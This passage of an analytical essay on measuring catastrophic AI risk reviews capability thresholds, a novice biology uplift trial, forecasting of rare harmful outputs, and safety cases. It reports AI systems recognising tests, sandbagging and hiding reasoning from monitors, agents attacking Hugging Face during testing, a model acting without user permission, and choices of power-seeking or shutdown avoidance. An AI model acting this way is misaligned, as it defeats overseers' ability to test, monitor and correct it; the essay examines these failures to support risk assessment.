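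Regulators have begun to ask for such models anyway. The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. A company can start its cyberattack model with crime statistics, but it has to choose nearly every number in a loss-of-control model by judgement, and the Code does not specify how reliable those numbers must be.

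## Testing the systems directly

AI developers can run a system thousands of times before they release it, whereas volcanologists can't trigger a super-eruption to study it. Developers can give the system dangerous tasks, switch off its safeguards and repeat a question until the system fails. These experiments don't require historical data, and they can replace some of the judgements in a causal model with measurements.

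Developers test both what a system can do and what it tends to do. One system may be able to write malicious software but refuse to, while another may be harmless only because it lacks the skill. In either case, someone still has to infer the risk in use from how the system behaved in a test.

### Capability thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the similar policies that leading developers have adopted. A developer defines a dangerous level of ability and tests for it during training and before release. It commits to halting development or release if a model reaches that level and the safeguards are too weak.

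OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Under the framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

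Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer underneath.

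OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then judged the remaining risk of severe harm low enough for release. The evidence for this judgement is weaker than the evidence that Astra is dangerous. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Automatic filters and monitoring should stop some of those attacks, but OpenAI gave no failure rate for the safeguards combined.

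A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. It is therefore harder to show that a model is below a threshold than above one, as Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons illustrate.

Anthropic also uses two levels. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because it could not replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would need. An outside review by MCNAIR noted that the public evidence depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, on designing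 RNA sequences, dated from May.

Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 that spring. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the earlier version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout weapon development. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to reach.

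The criticism is persuasive, since a model can now give a weapons team substantial help and still fall below CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models, but also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A rating of "below CB-2" therefore concerns one kind of ability and does not set an upper bound on the harm a model could do.

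Thresholds also work best for dangers that are easy to measure. OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, and it adds a danger to this list only if it can be measured. In 2025, it put the abilities that matter most for loss of control, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, in a separate group for further research.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

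A model that can answer difficult questions about viruses may still be little help to a beginner doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help in practice, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

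The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. These three tasks stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who checked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

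The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

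The upper end of 2.62 is a useful bound, but it applies only to novices who had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and the models of mid-2025. The participants did not have to obtain the materials or combine the tasks into one project. Many of them struggled to get good answers from the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with more practice, or with newer models, might gain more. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

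Developers have since assumed a larger effect. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026 and later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These decisions are consistent with the trial, because the models are newer and a developer may apply CB-1 protections as a precaution. But the best experimental evidence about novices comes from models that people have largely stopped using. The trial also fixed the number of participants, so it couldn't measure whether AI encourages more people to attempt such work. That could increase the danger even if each person's chance of success barely changed.

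### Forecasting rare failures

A test with a thousand prompts can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million prompts. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a million prompts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Popular AI systems receive billions of prompts a day, so a developer that waits for such failures to appear in testing will find most of them too late.

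Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence even if the model never writes it. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they calculate how close a reactor came to damaging its core.

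Most prompts have a negligible chance of producing the harmful answer, and the danger comes mainly from the few worst ones. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, suggests how the worst case should grow as the number of prompts rises. Jones and colleagues assumed that

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the chance of a harmful answer from a prompt so dangerous that only one in n is as bad. They estimated C and k from the ten worst prompts in the test and used the formula to predict p(n) for a larger number. In an invented example, the worst 1 in 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros halves with each tenfold step, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

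| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A developer who ran the first thousand prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The forecast is that someone who finds the worst of 100,000 prompts could get a harmful answer after about ten tries.

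Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all settings for this task, the method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst.

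They also predicted how often instructions that give a model a role, such as a health assistant, would lead it to choose actions like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with about 13,000 for the simpler method. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might behave differently when it can take the actions.

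The extrapolation resembles the one from medium-sized eruptions to super-eruptions, and the assumed formula corresponds to the straight-line case of the curve that Rougier and colleagues used. With AI, however, researchers can run the larger test and see whether the forecast was right. Jones and colleagues did this for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expected the line to hold from a thousand prompts to a billion, a factor of a million, but could not check it.

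The method also assumes that the thousand test prompts are a fair sample of the billion that follow. Jones and colleagues pointed out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model and that users may use a model in new settings. A developer can make the sample more representative by drawing test prompts from recent use, but it still won't cover attacks invented later.

Even a perfect forecast would give only the rate of a particular output. A developer could learn from it how often a model will reveal part of a recipe for a weapon, but not how many of the people who receive that information will build the weapon.

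### Safety cases

Test results alone do not show that a system is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers be able to explain why their systems do not pose unacceptable risk. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI.

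A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. The main claim might be that an AI agent cannot do serious harm outside the company during training. The developer could argue that the agent cannot reach the internet, and that if it does, a monitoring system will stop it in time. The evidence might be that all 300 attempts to break out failed and that the monitor caught all 300 staged escapes.

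With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on each failure rate is about 1%. If the two failures are independent, multiplying the bounds gives 1 in 10,000 for an escape that nobody stops. But the failures may be linked, like the safeguards in a causal model. In the worst case, every agent that broke out would also fool the monitor, and the bound would be 1%, a hundred times higher. The argument about how the failures are related can therefore matter more than the test results.

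In sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic described the ideal result as a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or using a system. It thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or to cover every scenario. They want separate risk models to supply those estimates. A developer could produce both a safety case and a risk model, but the bound would then be only as reliable as the risk model.

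OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a safety case made just before release would have come too late. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed measures, which include stronger barriers around the model, live monitoring that can pause a run, and records that an agent cannot alter. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard. The guidelines did not cover the use of models after training.

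thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also decided that the responsible way to train its most advanced models was without live internet access. That is easier to defend in a safety case than a claim about a model's intentions, because engineers can inspect a network connection.

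### How a good result can mislead

A test measures a system's ordinary behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it did not say so (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). A system that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being tested, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

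If a model passes 1,000 tests without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it usually behaves, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests give no bound. Developers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend measuring this and setting a limit above which work must stop.

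Developers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to evade monitors, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a model can evade a monitor on request, finding nothing with that monitor is weaker evidence that the model isn't already evading it.

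Like the causal models that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, tests cover only the failures that someone thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen, an approach that works only if the first failure is small.

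Test results can also become outdated quickly. In early September, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far. Later that month it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse in tests of honesty and proved more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. The case illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's warning against judging a program by its predecessor's record.

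New evidence can change the assessment of a whole series of models. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. In its September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic did not state a probability for either rating, so nobody can say how large the change was.

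Most of this evidence comes from the companies that want to sell the models. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests, but they depend on developers for much of their access.

In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. They wanted to base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures for this measure, and the proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

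### From one system to a century

A well-designed test can bound how often a particular model, with particular safeguards, fails in conditions like those of the test. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 covers all the AI systems built in the next hundred years. Suppose that developers release 20 advanced models a year, and that a sound safety case limits the chance of catastrophe from each one to 0.1%. Over a century there would be 2,000 models, and if their risks were independent, the upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 86%. To keep that bound below 1%, each safety case would have to limit the chance to about 1 in 200,000.

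Such a calculation would also leave out developers who make no safety case, people who remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and harm from many systems acting together. Developers also cannot test models that do not exist yet, and these make up most of the models in the century Ord's estimate covers.
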